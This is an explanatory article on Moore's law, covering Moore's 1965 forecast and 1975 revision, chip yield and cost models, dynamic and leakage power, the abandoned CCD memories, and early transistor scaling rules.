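# Moore's law as a forecast: the 1975 revision, the physical limits of transistors, and energy lost to leakage

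## Transistors, chips and doubling times

Moore's law is a forecast that the number of components on an integrated circuit, or chip, doubles at a regular interval. A chip is a piece of silicon that holds a whole electronic circuit. The American engineer Gordon Moore published the forecast in 1965 with an interval of one year, and in 1975 he lengthened the interval to about two years. Moore counted transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors as components. Almost all the components of a modern processor are transistors, so people now usually count only those.

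Chip makers kept the trend going mainly by shrinking the transistor, but leaking current, heat and the size of atoms now limit further shrinking. A few facts about transistors, factories and exponential growth help explain how those limits work and what they mean for forecasts of computing power.

### The transistor as a switch

Digital chips use the metal-oxide-semiconductor transistor, or MOS transistor. MIT OpenCourseWare lectures describe it as a sandwich of materials on a silicon surface. Two regions of the silicon, the source and the drain, lie a short distance apart. Both contain impurity atoms, such as phosphorus, that supply mobile electrons. The silicon between them contains a different impurity, such as boron, and normally blocks current between the two regions. The gate, a piece of conducting material, sits above this gap, and a very thin insulating layer, the gate insulator,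 separates it from the silicon. The path under the gate from source to drain is called the channel.

A voltage on the gate acts through the insulator to control the channel. As the gate becomes more positive, its electric field pulls electrons towards the surface of the silicon. At the threshold voltage, enough electrons have gathered to form a conducting layer between source and drain, and the switch is on. When the gate voltage drops again, the layer disappears and the switch turns off, according to MIT OpenCourseWare. A small current still leaks through when the switch is off. A second type of transistor works the same way with all the voltages reversed, and most digital chips pair the two types in an arrangement called CMOS (complementary MOS).

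The supply voltage is the voltage at which the chip's circuits run. A wire near the supply voltage stands for a 1, and a wire near zero volts stands for a 0. The simplest CMOS circuit, the inverter, has two transistors. One connects the output wire to the supply when the input is 0, and the other connects it to ground when the input is 1.

The switching speed of such a circuit depends on the gap between its supply voltage and its threshold voltage. *Leakage Current* (Kim, Austin, Blaauw and colleagues, 2003) gives the highest operating frequency as proportional to (V − V_th)^1.3 / V, where V is the supply voltage and V_th the threshold voltage. The frequency falls to zero when the supply voltage drops to the threshold. At the time, a typical threshold was 0.35 volts, around 30 percent of the highest supply voltage. To lower the supply voltage without slowing the chip, designers therefore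 have to lower the threshold too, which increases leakage.

### Wafers, defects and yield

Factories make many chips at once on a wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, describes the sequence. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive material. Light prints a pattern into the coating, and etching carves that pattern into the film. Machines then bombard chosen parts of the silicon with ions to change how well those parts conduct electricity. The factory repeats such steps for dozens of layers, which can take more than three months. A diamond saw then cuts the wafer into chips. The usual wafer is 300 millimetres across and may hold a few dozen large chips or thousands of small ones.

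Much of the economics of chipmaking comes from the printing step. The Dutch company ASML, which builds the printing machines, compares them to projectors. Light passes through a mask that carries the pattern, lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto the wafer, and the machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. One flash of light prints every transistor in the image. To a first approximation, then, a factory's costs depend on the area it processes, not on the number of transistors in that area. If a finer process cost no more per wafer, fitting twice as many transistors in the same area would cut the cost of each by about half.

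Some chips on every wafer fail. A defect is any physical flaw that can stop a circuit from working, such as a dust particle that joins two wires or a pinhole in an insulator. Whether a particle ruins a chip depends on its size and where it lands. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Yield Modeling* (2008), the defects that do the most damage are about as large as the circuit's smallest features, because much smaller ones rarely break anything and much larger ones are rare. Finer circuits are therefore vulnerable to particles that would not have damaged older ones.

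Yield is the share of chips that work. Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, derives the simplest formula for it. If defects fall at random, averaging D per square centimetre, and a single defect ruins a chip of area A, the yield is e^(−DA), the probability that no defect lands on the chip. Yield therefore falls as chip area increases. Greaves (2012) calculates the effect on chip prices in a teaching example, where a wafer costs $5,000 and 0.5 percent of its square millimetres have defects, or about half a defect per square centimetre. The last column below shows his prices divided by chip area.

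| Chip area (mm²) | Chips per wafer | Working chips | Cost per working chip | Cost per working mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,000 | 8,910 | $0.56 | $0.28 |
| 28 | 643 | 559 | $8.95 | $0.32 |
| 141 | 128 | 63 | $79.41 | $0.56 |
| 316 | 57 | 12 | $427.85 | $1.35 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because the simple formula underestimates the yield of large chips. Leachman points out that real defects cluster, so several can fall on one chip while its neighbours have none. Still, at a given defect density, silicon costs more per square millimetre in large working chips than in small ones.

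The table leaves out the cost of each chip's package and connections. This cost has the opposite effect, because a chip with more components spreads it over more of them. The cost per component therefore reaches a minimum somewhere between very small and very large chips. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) forecast the number of components at that minimum, which is lower than the largest number anyone could build.

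### Component count, density, cost and speed

People use "Moore's law" for at least four quantities: the number of components per chip, the transistor density (transistors per unit of chip area), the cost per transistor, and the speed of computing. The term has been used loosely for a long time. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* describes how interpretations spread from the cost of making chips to processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development, often far beyond what Moore had assumed.

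An imaginary chip has an area of 10 square millimetres. Components fill half of its surface, and wiring and empty space fill the rest. Each component occupies 0.001 square millimetres, so the chip holds 5,000. If the manufacturer doubles the chip's area, it holds 10,000. If a better printing process then makes every length 30 percent smaller, each component needs about half its former area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and the count rises to about 20,000. If designers also pack the layout more tightly, so that components fill three quarters of the surface, the chip holds about 30,000. The count has grown by a factor of about 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6, but density has only tripled, from 500 to about 1,500 components per square millimetre, because enlarging the chip does not change density. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the industry's actual growth into these three factors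 when he revised his forecast.

Real processors show the same gap between count and density. Intel's 4004 of 1971 had about 2,250 transistors on 12 square millimetres, and its 80486 of 1989 had about 1.18 million on 173 square millimetres. The count rose roughly 520-fold, the area 14-fold and the density 36-fold. Recently, the word "chip" has also come to include several pieces of silicon that work as one, as in Nvidia's Rubin processor of 2026, which has 336 billion transistors.

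The cost of a transistor depends on the cost of making a wafer as well as on density. The textbook supplement *Integrated Circuit Cost* gives the cost of a chip as the cost of the wafer divided by the number of working chips on it. Dividing that by the number of transistors per chip gives the cost of one transistor. Suppose a new process doubles the density and leaves chip area and yield unchanged. If a wafer costs 50 percent more than before, each transistor becomes 25 percent cheaper. If a wafer costs twice as much, each transistor costs the same as before, even though the number per chip has doubled.

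Speed depends less directly on the number of components than cost does. It depends on the clock frequency (the number of steps a circuit takes per second) and on how much useful work the circuit does in each step. A designer can use twice as many transistors to add a second processor core, which halves the running time of a program that splits neatly into two parts but doesn't speed up a program that does not split.

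### Where the power goes

A chip turns practically all the electrical power it draws into heat, so its power consumption decides how hard it is to cool. Kim and colleagues write the total as

P = A × C × V² × f + V × I_leak

The first term is dynamic power, which a chip uses when its circuits switch. A is the activity, the fraction of the chip's logic gates (elementary circuits such as inverters) that switch in a given clock cycle. C is the total capacitance, the amount of charge the wires and transistors take up per volt. V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. The second term is static power, which the chip loses whether or not anything switches. It equals the supply voltage times the total leakage current, I_leak.

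Dynamic power depends on the square of the voltage because of the way a wire charges. To charge a wire of capacitance C from zero to the supply voltage V, the power supply delivers an energy of C × V². Half of it turns into heat in the resistance of the transistor that connects the wire to the supply. The other half is stored on the wire and becomes heat when the wire returns to zero. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a processor in which 100 million wires charge and discharge in every cycle. With a capacitance of one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farad) per wire, a supply of one volt and a clock of one gigahertz (a billion cycles per second), dynamic power is 100 watts. At 3.3 volts, a common supply voltage in older chips, the same circuit would use nearly 11 times as much.

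Voltage is therefore the most effective thing to lower, but lowering it also slows the chip. In the approximation that Kim and colleagues use for chips of 2003, halving the supply voltage from its maximum reduces the frequency to slightly under 30 percent of its maximum. Dynamic power then drops to about 7 percent (0.25 from the voltage times 0.29 from the frequency). Each operation uses a quarter of the dynamic energy but takes about three and a half times as long. Leakage continues during the extra time, so the energy it wastes can offset part of the dynamic energy saved.

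Dynamic and static power also call for different remedies. A designer can hold the inputs of an unused part of the chip steady, so that nothing in it switches and its dynamic power falls to zero, but it still draws static power. To stop that, the chip has to cut the supply to the unused part, which erases whatever its ordinary circuits were storing, and restoring the supply takes time.

### The arithmetic of doubling

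A quantity that doubles at a regular interval grows over any period by

growth factor = 2^(years / doubling time)

In 1975, Moore revised the doubling time from one year to two, which cut the projected growth over a decade from a factor of 1,024 (ten doublings) to a factor of 32 (five doublings). In yearly terms, projected growth fell from 100 percent to 41 percent. People also often quote a doubling time of 18 months, which would give a factor of about 100 in ten years.

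Small errors in the doubling time become large errors in a long forecast. Over 20 years, changing the doubling time from two years to three reduces the predicted growth about tenfold, from a factor of 1,024 to about 100.

The formula also gives the doubling time when the total growth is known. The 520-fold rise in transistor count from the 4004 to the 80486 is about nine doublings in 18 years, or one every two years. The 36-fold rise in density is just over five doublings, or one about every three and a half years. Two hand-picked processors can't test Moore's forecast, but they show how much the doubling time depends on the quantity measured. Many disputes over whether Moore's law still holds arise from the choice of quantity.

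### A trend and not a law of physics

The formula for dynamic power follows from the physics of electric charge and holds for any CMOS chip. Moore's doubling time was instead an extrapolation from past data, and no physical principle required the trend to continue. The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that he drew a line through five points, the component counts of the cheapest circuits from 1959 to 1964, and extended it to 1975.

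Physics limits how far transistors can shrink, since a transistor cannot be smaller than the atoms in it. How fast the industry approaches such limits depends on research budgets, the price of factories, whether customers pay for better chips, and the forecast itself. The Computer History Museum calls Moore's prediction self-fulfilling, because engineers took it as the schedule they had to meet. A forecast that an industry adopts as its target can stay accurate for longer than the original data gave reason to expect, so its past accuracy partly reflects how much companies were willing to spend on keeping it true.

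## Moore's forecast of 1965 and its revision in 1975

In 1965 Moore was the research director of Fairchild Semiconductor, a California company that made some of the earliest chips. The trade magazine *Electronics* asked him to forecast the next ten years of the semiconductor components business. The military was the main customer for chips, and many other buyers did not want them. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalled their objections. These buyers doubted that chips were reliable because they could not measure each transistor inside. They also expected yields to fall almost to zero, because factories then made single transistors with yields of only 10 to 20 percent. If each of eight transistors has a 20 percent chance of working, and each fails independently of the others, all eight work only about once in 390,000 attempts.

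That calculation underestimated chip yields because defects cluster, so neighbouring transistors do not fail independently. Moore reported that by 1965 factories were making ordinary chips with yields comparable to those of single transistors.

People inside the industry did not agree about its future either. At a conference in New York in 1964, one executive forecast that in about ten years the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year. Another expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, and a third expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Moore later pointed out that these figures together implied that the whole industry would need 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000. At the time, he thought the forecast of 750 million gates was perceptive and the one of 250,000 gates per wafer ridiculous. The industry did reach 250,000 gates per wafer, and 750 million gates a year turned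 out to be far too low.

Moore had a commercial reason to write about the future of chips. *Moore's Law@50* (Laws, 2015) reports that his article began as an internal Fairchild document meant to encourage customers to design the newest chips into their computers. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the forecast at Fairchild and Intel, goes further, describing the forecast as a tool that Moore designed partly to sell his companies' chips. In Moore's own, milder account, he wanted readers to understand that chips would become the cheap way to build electronics, so he built the article around cost.

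### The cheapest number of components

Adding components to a chip spreads the cost of its package over more of them but lowers its yield. Moore wrote that in simple circuits, doubling the number of components nearly halves the cost of each one. As more are added, the loss of yield eventually outweighs the saving, so the cost per component has a minimum.

In a simple model of the curve, a chip costs $10 to make and package regardless of the number of components, n, and yield falls as e^(−n/50). The cost per component on a working chip is then $10 / (n × e^(−n/50)).

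| Components on the chip | Yield | Cost per working component |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | $1.22 |
| 25 | 61% | $0.66 |
| 50 | 37% | $0.54 |
| 100 | 14% | $0.74 |
| 200 | 2% | $2.73 |

The cost per component is lowest at 50 components. At that point, adding one more spreads the fixed cost over 2 percent more components but also lowers the yield by 2 percent, so the two effects cancel. The cost curve is fairly flat near the minimum and then rises steeply. A chip with 100 components costs 36 percent more per component than a chip with 50, and a chip with 200 costs five times as much per component.

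If the factory reduces its defects, yield falls more slowly as components are added, and the cost per component is lowest at a higher number of components. If the yield becomes e^(−n/1,000), for example, the lowest cost is at 1,000 components, each costing less than 3 cents.

In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 in 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965. The simple model would cut the cost per component to a twentieth for the same increase in components, so his estimate implies that the larger chip would cost about twice as much. His forecast for 1970 depended on customers wanting such chips in at least moderate quantities, because otherwise the cost of designing a chip would be spread over too few copies.

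Moore forecast that in 1975 the cost per component would be lowest on chips with 65,000 components. He got this number by extending a line on a graph, not from a cost curve.

### Five points and a straight line

The graph plotted the number of components against the year, on a scale where each step up meant a doubling. Growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line on such a scale. Moore began with a single transistor in 1959, because Fairchild's process for making it became the basis for practical chips. He added Fairchild chips from later years, the last of which had about 60 components and was still in the company's laboratory.

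Moore's 1965 article did not name the devices on its graph. In 1967 Moore asked a colleague, Harry Sello, to prepare slides of the chips for a talk, and Moore's handwritten key to Sello's photograph survived among Sello's papers. In *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*, Laws (2019) used the key to work out which chips the graph probably showed. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* describes each device and gives its component count. The last column of the table below shows the counts that exact annual doubling from one component in 1959 would give.

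| Year on the graph | Probable device | Components | Annual doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 | 8 |
| 1963 | Half of a shift-register stage | 18 | 16 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop, which stores one bit | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | Decimal counter | 58 | 64 |

The chip for 1963 is the least certain. Sello's photograph shows a 33-component chip for that year, while Moore's graph has a point at about 18 components. Laws suggests that Sello couldn't find the 18-component chip and photographed a different one made with the same technology.

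The number 65,000 follows from the line, since sixteen annual doublings from one component in 1959 give 2^16, or 65,536, in 1975. The slope hardly depends on the 1959 point, which is a single transistor rather than a chip. A straight-line fit to the four chips alone also gives almost exactly one doubling a year. The two newer chips in Sello's photograph stayed close to the line, with 125 components in 1966 and an estimated 264 in 1967, against 128 and 256 on the line.

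Still, the four chips covered only three years and came from one company, and Moore extended their trend for another ten years. He expected the rate to hold or even increase in the short term. He called the longer term "a bit more uncertain", but saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, a speech to engineers who print chips, Moore (1995) said that he had not expected much precision and had mainly wanted to show that the technology had a future.

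In the speech, Moore also explains a change in what he was counting. His 1965 forecast was for the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. Later checks, including his own, used the most complex chips on the market. Moore treated the two numbers as close because the cost per component rises so steeply beyond its minimum. In the simple model above, a manufacturer could double the cheapest number of components for a moderate penalty but would rarely want to quadruple it, so the two numbers can differ by a factor of about two. That difference is small next to the thousandfold growth he forecast, but it matters when judging whether the forecast was exactly right.

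### Space, yield and heat

Moore checked whether 65,000 components would fit on a wafer, since extending the trend line did not show that such a circuit could be built. Factories could already place high-performance transistors two mils apart, centre to centre. A mil is a thousandth of an inch, or about 25 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). A square two mils on each side could also hold a resistor or a few diodes. At that spacing, 500 components fit along an inch and 250,000 fit in a square inch, so 65,000 need about a quarter of a square inch.

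That is a square about half an inch across. Wafers then were usually an inch or more in diameter, and a round one-inch wafer has room for only one such square. Moore's remark that such a circuit could be built "on a single wafer" was therefore literal. His calculation left no room between components for wiring. He expected factories to run the wires above the components in several metal layers separated by insulation, a method engineers were already developing.

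A chip that takes up most of a wafer needs a very low density of defects. Moore argued that nothing fundamental prevented this. Chips are not subject to the thermodynamic limits on yield found in many chemical reactions, so in principle every chip could work. Manufacturers had not pushed yields higher because packages cost far more than the silicon inside them, so better yields would have saved little. He thought higher yields required engineering effort and a financial reason to make it, but no new science.

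Chips with tens of thousands of components turned out to need much less silicon than Moore had allowed. Rosenbaum, Caves and colleagues (1975) described a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits on an area of 136 by 169 mils. If each bit counts as two components, as Moore counted similar memories, each component took up about 0.7 square mils, including its share of the surrounding circuits, compared with Moore's allowance of four. His check was conservative because it assumed the dimensions of 1965, and factories later printed much finer patterns.

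Moore discussed heat in one short section. He wrote that an ordinary computer of 1965, shrunk to the volume of its components alone, would glow brightly. He expected chips to avoid this problem because they are flat, so every source of heat is close to a surface that can be cooled. He added that circuits use power mainly to charge and discharge wires and other capacitances, and that a small circuit has less capacitance to charge. Smaller dimensions would let a circuit run faster for the same power per unit area. Constant-field scaling later provided exact rules for this last claim.

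Moore's argument covers the dynamic power term of the power formula but not the leakage term. Leaving out leakage was reasonable for the ten years he was forecasting.

Moore was more cautious about whether customers would want the largest chips that factories could build. A computer maker has to minimise the cost of a whole system, including its design, and he thought it might be cheaper to assemble large systems from smaller chips in separate packages.

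### Three sources of growth

By 1975 Moore had left Fairchild and co-founded the chip maker Intel. That year he reviewed the forecast at the International Electron Devices Meeting, a conference of the engineering society IEEE. The component counts of the most complex chips of the previous ten years were close to his forecast. The latest, a 16,384-bit memory, had about 32,000 components by his count, compared with the 65,000 he had forecast for 1975.

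The number of components per chip had grown several hundredfold since 1965, and the forecast was too high by a factor of two, which put the industry one year behind it. The comparison somewhat favors the forecast, because the memory was the most complex device on the market and Moore did not show that it also had the cheapest components.

For his next forecast, Moore wanted to know what had produced the growth. He split the increase since 1959 into three factors that multiply together: larger area, finer printing and tighter layout. The earlier example of an imaginary chip used the same division. He estimated the real factors in steps.

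He began with chip area. The areas of the largest chips followed a fairly straight line on his graph and had grown about 20-fold over the 16 years.

He then estimated the effect of finer printing on density. The first chips had lines one mil (about 25 micrometres) wide, and the memory of 1975 had lines 5 micrometres wide. The gaps between lines matter as much as the lines, so he used the average of line width and spacing. Density is inversely proportional to the square of that average, so a fivefold reduction would raise density 25-fold. The trend line he fitted to the whole period gave a factor of about 32.

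Annual doubling from 1959 to 1975 implied growth of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips and finer lines together accounted for a factor of 640 (20 × 32). Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness".

The phrase covers ways of fitting more components into the same area without printing finer lines. Early chips devoted much of their surface to wiring and to structures that isolated the components. Designers gradually reduced this space and made the components as small as the printing process allowed. The change to MOS transistors also helped, because they pack more tightly than the type used in the first chips.

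The factors are easier to compare as doublings, which add up instead of multiplying.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 21% |
| Finer lines and gaps | 32 | 5.0 | 24% |
| Circuit and device cleverness | about 100 | 6.7 | 34% |
| All three together | about 65,000 | 16.0 | 100% |

Cleverness had contributed more than either of the other two factors. But Moore calculated its contribution as whatever the other two left unexplained, so any error in the total or in the other estimates ended up in this factor. He also based the total on annual doubling rather than on actual growth. The real memory had 32,000 components, half as many as annual doubling implied. Using that number reduces the factor for cleverness from about 100 to about 50, which is still the largest of the three.

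The estimates for area and line width do not depend on the total, so they give a firmer basis for a forecast. A factor of 640 over 16 years is 9.3 doublings, or one every 1.7 years. This was the rate to expect if cleverness stopped contributing and the other trends continued.

Moore arrived at two years by rounding. Larger chips and finer lines had supplied 9.3 of the 16 doublings, or 58 percent. Moore explained in 1995 that he had noticed the share was closer to 60 percent than to half, but did not think the data good enough to insist on the difference. He therefore used half, which reduced the old rate of one doubling a year to one every two years.

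Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) appears to misread Moore's 60 percent, a share of past progress, as growth of 60 percent a year. That rate gives a doubling time of about 18 months. Without cleverness, growth is about 50 percent a year, as the same article calculates from the separate factors.

### Why charge-coupled memories left little to gain

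Moore expected the gains from clever design to run out because the last chip on his graph, a charge-coupled device (CCD), was a kind of memory with almost no unused space between its storage cells.

In *The CCD Memory in Microcomputer Systems*, Kornstein explains how Intel's version, the 2416, worked. A row of insulated gates, like those of transistors, lies above a continuous strip of silicon. A positive voltage on one gate creates a pocket in the silicon below that can hold a packet of electrons. A filled pocket can stand for a 1 and an empty one for a 0. To move the packet, the chip also puts a positive voltage on the neighbouring gates, which widens the pocket and lets the electrons spread along it. The chip then switches off the original gate, and the electrons collect under the next one. Four timing signals repeat this along the whole row, so all the bits move forward together.

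An ordinary transistor needs its own source and drain, and a circuit usually needs metal contacts to reach them. The cells inside a CCD array need none of these, because each gate passes charge directly to the next. Kornstein describes input and output connections only at the ends of each row. The gates can sit as close together as the printing process allows.

This dense design made access slow. The 2416 held 64 loops of 256 bits, and a bit had to travel around its loop to a reading circuit before the computer could use it. Intel (1975) listed an average wait of 100 microseconds. Intel meant the chip to replace magnetic disks and drums, which were even slower. For main memory, computers used dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as charge on a capacitor and reaches it through a transistor. DRAM can read any bit directly, but it needs more space per bit.

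With the CCD, designers had removed nearly everything that was not a storage cell. Moore thought better packing could increase density further by less than a factor of four, and only in memories that, like the CCD, pass their data along in a row.

The remaining factor of four equals two doublings. Cleverness had contributed 6.7 doublings in 16 years, and at that rate the last two would take just under five years. This fits the timing of Moore's forecast that growth would slow over the following few years, to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

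The rest of the forecast depended on larger chips and finer lines, and Moore expected neither to reach a limit soon. His trend line put chip area at about 90,000 square mils in 1980. A square chip of that area would measure 0.3 inches on each side, which was small compared with the three-inch wafers then in use. Larger chips would need fewer defects per unit area, but he argued, as he had in 1965, that no physical law set a minimum defect density and that manufacturers would reduce defects as long as it was profitable.

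Lines could also become much finer before atoms or the charge of single electrons mattered. Engineers had already made individual devices with dimensions below one micrometre. Moore therefore expected no basic problem until the average width of lines and gaps fell to a micrometre or less. Narrowing them from 5 micrometres to 1 would raise density 25-fold, about as much as finer printing had contributed since 1959. Electron beams or X-rays seemed able to print lines that fine.

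Not every extrapolation in the paper had such an argument behind it. Moore also remarked that wafers had grown about as fast as chips and could be expected to continue doing so. A colleague at Intel later extended that trend to 2000 and got a wafer 57 inches across. When Moore recounted this, with some amusement, the industry was using 300-millimetre (about 12-inch) wafers. The trend had fitted the past reasonably well, but Moore had not asked what would sustain it for another 25 years.

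### The memories that never reached the market

In the paper, Moore attributes the gradual slowdown to how little room was left for cleverness in design. In later accounts, he gave a more personal reason. Intel had a 64-kilobit CCD memory almost ready to announce and was working on a 256-kilobit one. By his way of counting, they would have had about 131,000 and 524,000 components, which his original forecast put in 1976 and 1978.

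The new memories would therefore have kept annual doubling going for several years. In his 2003 talk *No Exponential is Forever*, Moore said his data indicated that the rate should change at once, but what he saw in the laboratory suggested that it wouldn't. So he predicted that annual doubling would continue for another five years.

People outside Moore's company, Intel, were just as hopeful about CCDs. Gilbert Amelio, who worked for its competitor Fairchild, predicted in *Device Design for CCD Digital Memory* that by 1980 manufacturers would ship more bits of CCD memory each year than of any other semiconductor memory. He expected 64-kilobit CCDs to pack three or four times as many bits into a given area as DRAM did, at about a quarter of the price per bit. He estimated that CCDs, being much slower, had to be two to four times cheaper than DRAM to find a market.

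Then memory chips began to lose bits at random. The affected cells worked correctly afterwards, so the fault was not a permanent defect. May and Woods (1979), in *Alpha-particle-induced soft errors in dynamic memories*, traced these "soft errors" to the chips' packaging, which contained a few parts per million of uranium and thorium. As these elements decay, they emit alpha particles, which are fast, heavy fragments of atomic nuclei. An alpha particle that enters the silicon knocks electrons loose along its path. If enough of these electrons collect in a storage cell, the cell's value changes.

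One particle could do this because it can free several times as many electrons as the smallest charge packet in a CCD memory contains. Amelio wrote that the memory's reading circuit had to detect packets as small as 50 femtocoulombs, or about 300,000 electrons. Freeing one electron in silicon takes about 3.6 electronvolts, so an alpha particle with an energy of 5 million electronvolts can free about 1.4 million. Only some of these electrons reach any one cell, but a fraction is enough to turn an empty pocket into a full one.

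DRAM suffered from the same errors, but CCDs were especially sensitive. Moore connected this sensitivity with their success in digital cameras. A camera sensor has to collect the electrons that light releases in the silicon, and a device that does this well also collects those released by alpha particles. Intel found its CCDs very useful for studying the problem and testing remedies for DRAM, but it never introduced a second CCD memory.

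Moore blamed the soft errors for this. The economics may also have contributed, since a slow memory that needed a large price advantage had little room for extra costs. Like Intel, other companies gave up on the technology. Many vendors announced CCD memories with fanfare during the 1970s, but the products failed in the market, according to the Computer History Museum's *1977*.

Without the new CCDs, the most complex chips fell behind the 1965 line almost immediately. If each cell counts as one transistor and one capacitor, the 64-kilobit DRAM has about as many components as the 64-kilobit CCD would have had. The DRAM should have arrived in 1976 according to the 1965 line, but Semiconductor Digest reports that manufacturers did not sell it until 1979. That was two doublings in the four years after the 16-kilobit CCD of 1975.

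### Moore's own check in 1995

In the 1995 speech, Moore compared 20 years of chips with his forecast. The growth rate had changed in 1975, not in 1980 as he had forecast. He said he should have started a new trend line at the 32,000 components of the actual 1975 memory chip and drawn it at the slope implied by larger chips and finer circuit features.

The most complex memory in 1995 was the 64-megabit DRAM, which Moore expected to go on sale that year or the next. It stores 67 million bits. A fair comparison with the CCD of 1975 counts two components per bit for both, which gives the DRAM 134 million components, excluding the circuits around its memory cells.

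The table below starts every projection from the actual 1975 device, with two components for each of its 16,384 bits, or 32,768 in all.

| Doubling time from 1975 | Components in 1979 | Components in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| One year throughout | 524,000 | 34 billion |
| One year until 1980, then two years (Moore's 1975 forecast) | 524,000 | 190 million |
| 1.7 years throughout | 165,000 | 105 million |
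| Two years throughout | 131,000 | 34 million |
| Actual memory chips | 131,000 | 134 million |

The real chips went through 12 doublings in 20 years, or one every 1.67 years. If the 64-megabit memory went on sale in 1996 rather than 1995, the figure is 1.75 years. Moore's data on chip area and line width had implied one every 1.7 years.

The doubling time depends on how one counts, but either way growth was faster than one doubling every two years. Moore's 1995 chart showed transistors for the later chips, while its starting point of 32,000 included other components. If the 64-megabit memory counts as 67 million transistors and the starting point stays the same, the doubling time becomes 1.8 years. Semiconductor Digest notes that any switch from components to transistors creates a break in the trend.

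Moore looked separately at the two trends behind the close match, in case one had sped up while the other slowed down. Both had stayed close to their earlier rates. The gain in density from finer lines was almost exactly on the pre-1975 trend, perhaps slightly above it. Chip area had grown slightly more slowly than before, but the difference was within the uncertainty of the data. Splitting the growth into its sources had therefore worked well. Moore had used it to identify the source that was about to run out and to predict nearly the right rate for the others.

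Moore then departed from that result twice. He rounded 58 percent down to half, which made the long-term rate too slow and after 20 years would have left the forecast too low by a factor of about three. He also allowed five more years of annual doubling, which made the forecast too high. He made this second mistake because he knew which memories Intel was developing and treated them as certain to reach the market. "I knew too much", Moore wrote in 2006. He did not know about the radioactive traces in the memories' packages, which Intel's researchers had yet to discover.

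The two mistakes worked in opposite directions and had nearly cancelled out by 1995. Starting from the real 1975 device, the forecast Moore published was four times too high in 1979 but only about 40 percent too high in 1995. Someone who checked it only in 1995 would have found it nearly as accurate as the 1.7-year line and missed that its rate was wrong both before and after 1980.

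## How shrinking kept chips cool: scaling rules from 1972 to about 2000

In 1975 Moore expected no basic obstacle to finer lines until they were about a micrometre wide. Hoeneisen and Mead (1971) had already calculated how small a MOS transistor could become before it stopped working. Their paper, *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics*, appeared in a journal in July 1972.

### The smallest workable transistor

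Hoeneisen and Mead found that two effects set the minimum size of a transistor. One is breakdown of the gate oxide, the layer of silicon dioxide that then insulated the gate. The electric field across the oxide equals the voltage divided by the thickness, and a strong enough field destroys the layer. A smaller transistor needs a thinner oxide so that the gate keeps control of the channel, but at a given voltage, a thinner oxide is exposed to a stronger field.

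The other effect is punch-through. The source and drain are each surrounded by a depletion region, a zone that the electric field has cleared of mobile charge. If the source and drain are too close together, these regions meet, and current flows from one terminal to the other regardless of the gate voltage. Adding more impurities to the silicon narrows the depletion regions, but it also raises the gate voltage needed to switch the transistor on, which puts more electrical stress on the oxide.

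Hoeneisen and Mead's smallest transistor had a channel a tenth as long as the shortest of the day. *MOSFET Scaling* (Critchlow, 1999) gives its dimensions at a 2-volt supply as a channel 0.4 micrometres long and an oxide 14 nanometres (billionths of a metre) thick. Hoeneisen and Mead thought that electron beams could print such devices, and they envisaged chips with 10 to 100 million transistors per square centimetre. The 16,384-bit memory of 1975 had about 220,000 components per square centimetre, so their limit allowed between five and nine more doublings of density.

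The industry later shrank transistors well below these dimensions. By the late 1990s, according to Critchlow, companies were making 1.8-volt chips with channels shorter than 0.15 micrometres and oxides about 4 nanometres thick. The field across such an oxide is about 0.45 volts per nanometre, about three times the 0.14 volts per nanometre in the 1972 design. Manufacturers had learned to grow oxides that survived the stronger field. They had also learned to place impurities at chosen depths by firing ions into the silicon, which limited punch-through without heavy doping everywhere.

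Electrons can also tunnel through an insulator only a few atoms thick, even if it does not break down. *The Relentless March of the MOSFET Gate Oxide Thickness to Zero* (2000) therefore put the practical minimum thickness of silicon dioxide at about 1.3 nanometres. *CMOS design near the limit of scaling* (Taur, 2002) listed tunnelling as a fundamental limit, along with the thermal energy of electrons and the distance over which a gate can control a channel.

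Hoeneisen and Mead also saw that heat might limit chips before transistor size did. Many MOS circuits of the time drew a steady current even when nothing switched, and power was the main limit on how many of them a chip could hold. CMOS circuits draw current mainly while switching, but power still limited their speed or density.

### Shrinking everything by the same factor

A group at IBM found a way to shrink transistors without making the chip hotter. In 1970 the company wanted a memory that was faster than magnetic disks and cheaper than main memory. Managers set a target of a thousandth of a cent per bit, about a thousandth of what main memory then cost. Robert Dennard proposed building the new memory from the one-transistor DRAM cell he had invented. To meet the target, the group needed to reduce dimensions from about 5 micrometres to 1.

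Reducing a transistor's dimensions alone did not work. Dennard (1981) recalled that the threshold voltage dropped steeply once the source and drain were less than about 4 micrometres apart, because their depletion regions began to merge. The width of a depletion region is proportional to √(V/N), where V is the voltage across it and N is the concentration of impurities in the silicon. If designers divide V by a factor k and multiply N by k, the width is also divided by k, and they can then divide every other dimension by k. Engineers call this method constant-field scaling because voltage and distance shrink by the same factor, so the electric field keeps the same strength and pattern.

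The idea had precedents. The Computer History Museum's *1974* lists a 1962 report by Thomas Stanley of the David Sarnoff Research Center on scaling principles for field-effect transistors, the family that includes MOS transistors. The IBM group later worked out how scaling would affect whole chips and built a transistor to test it.

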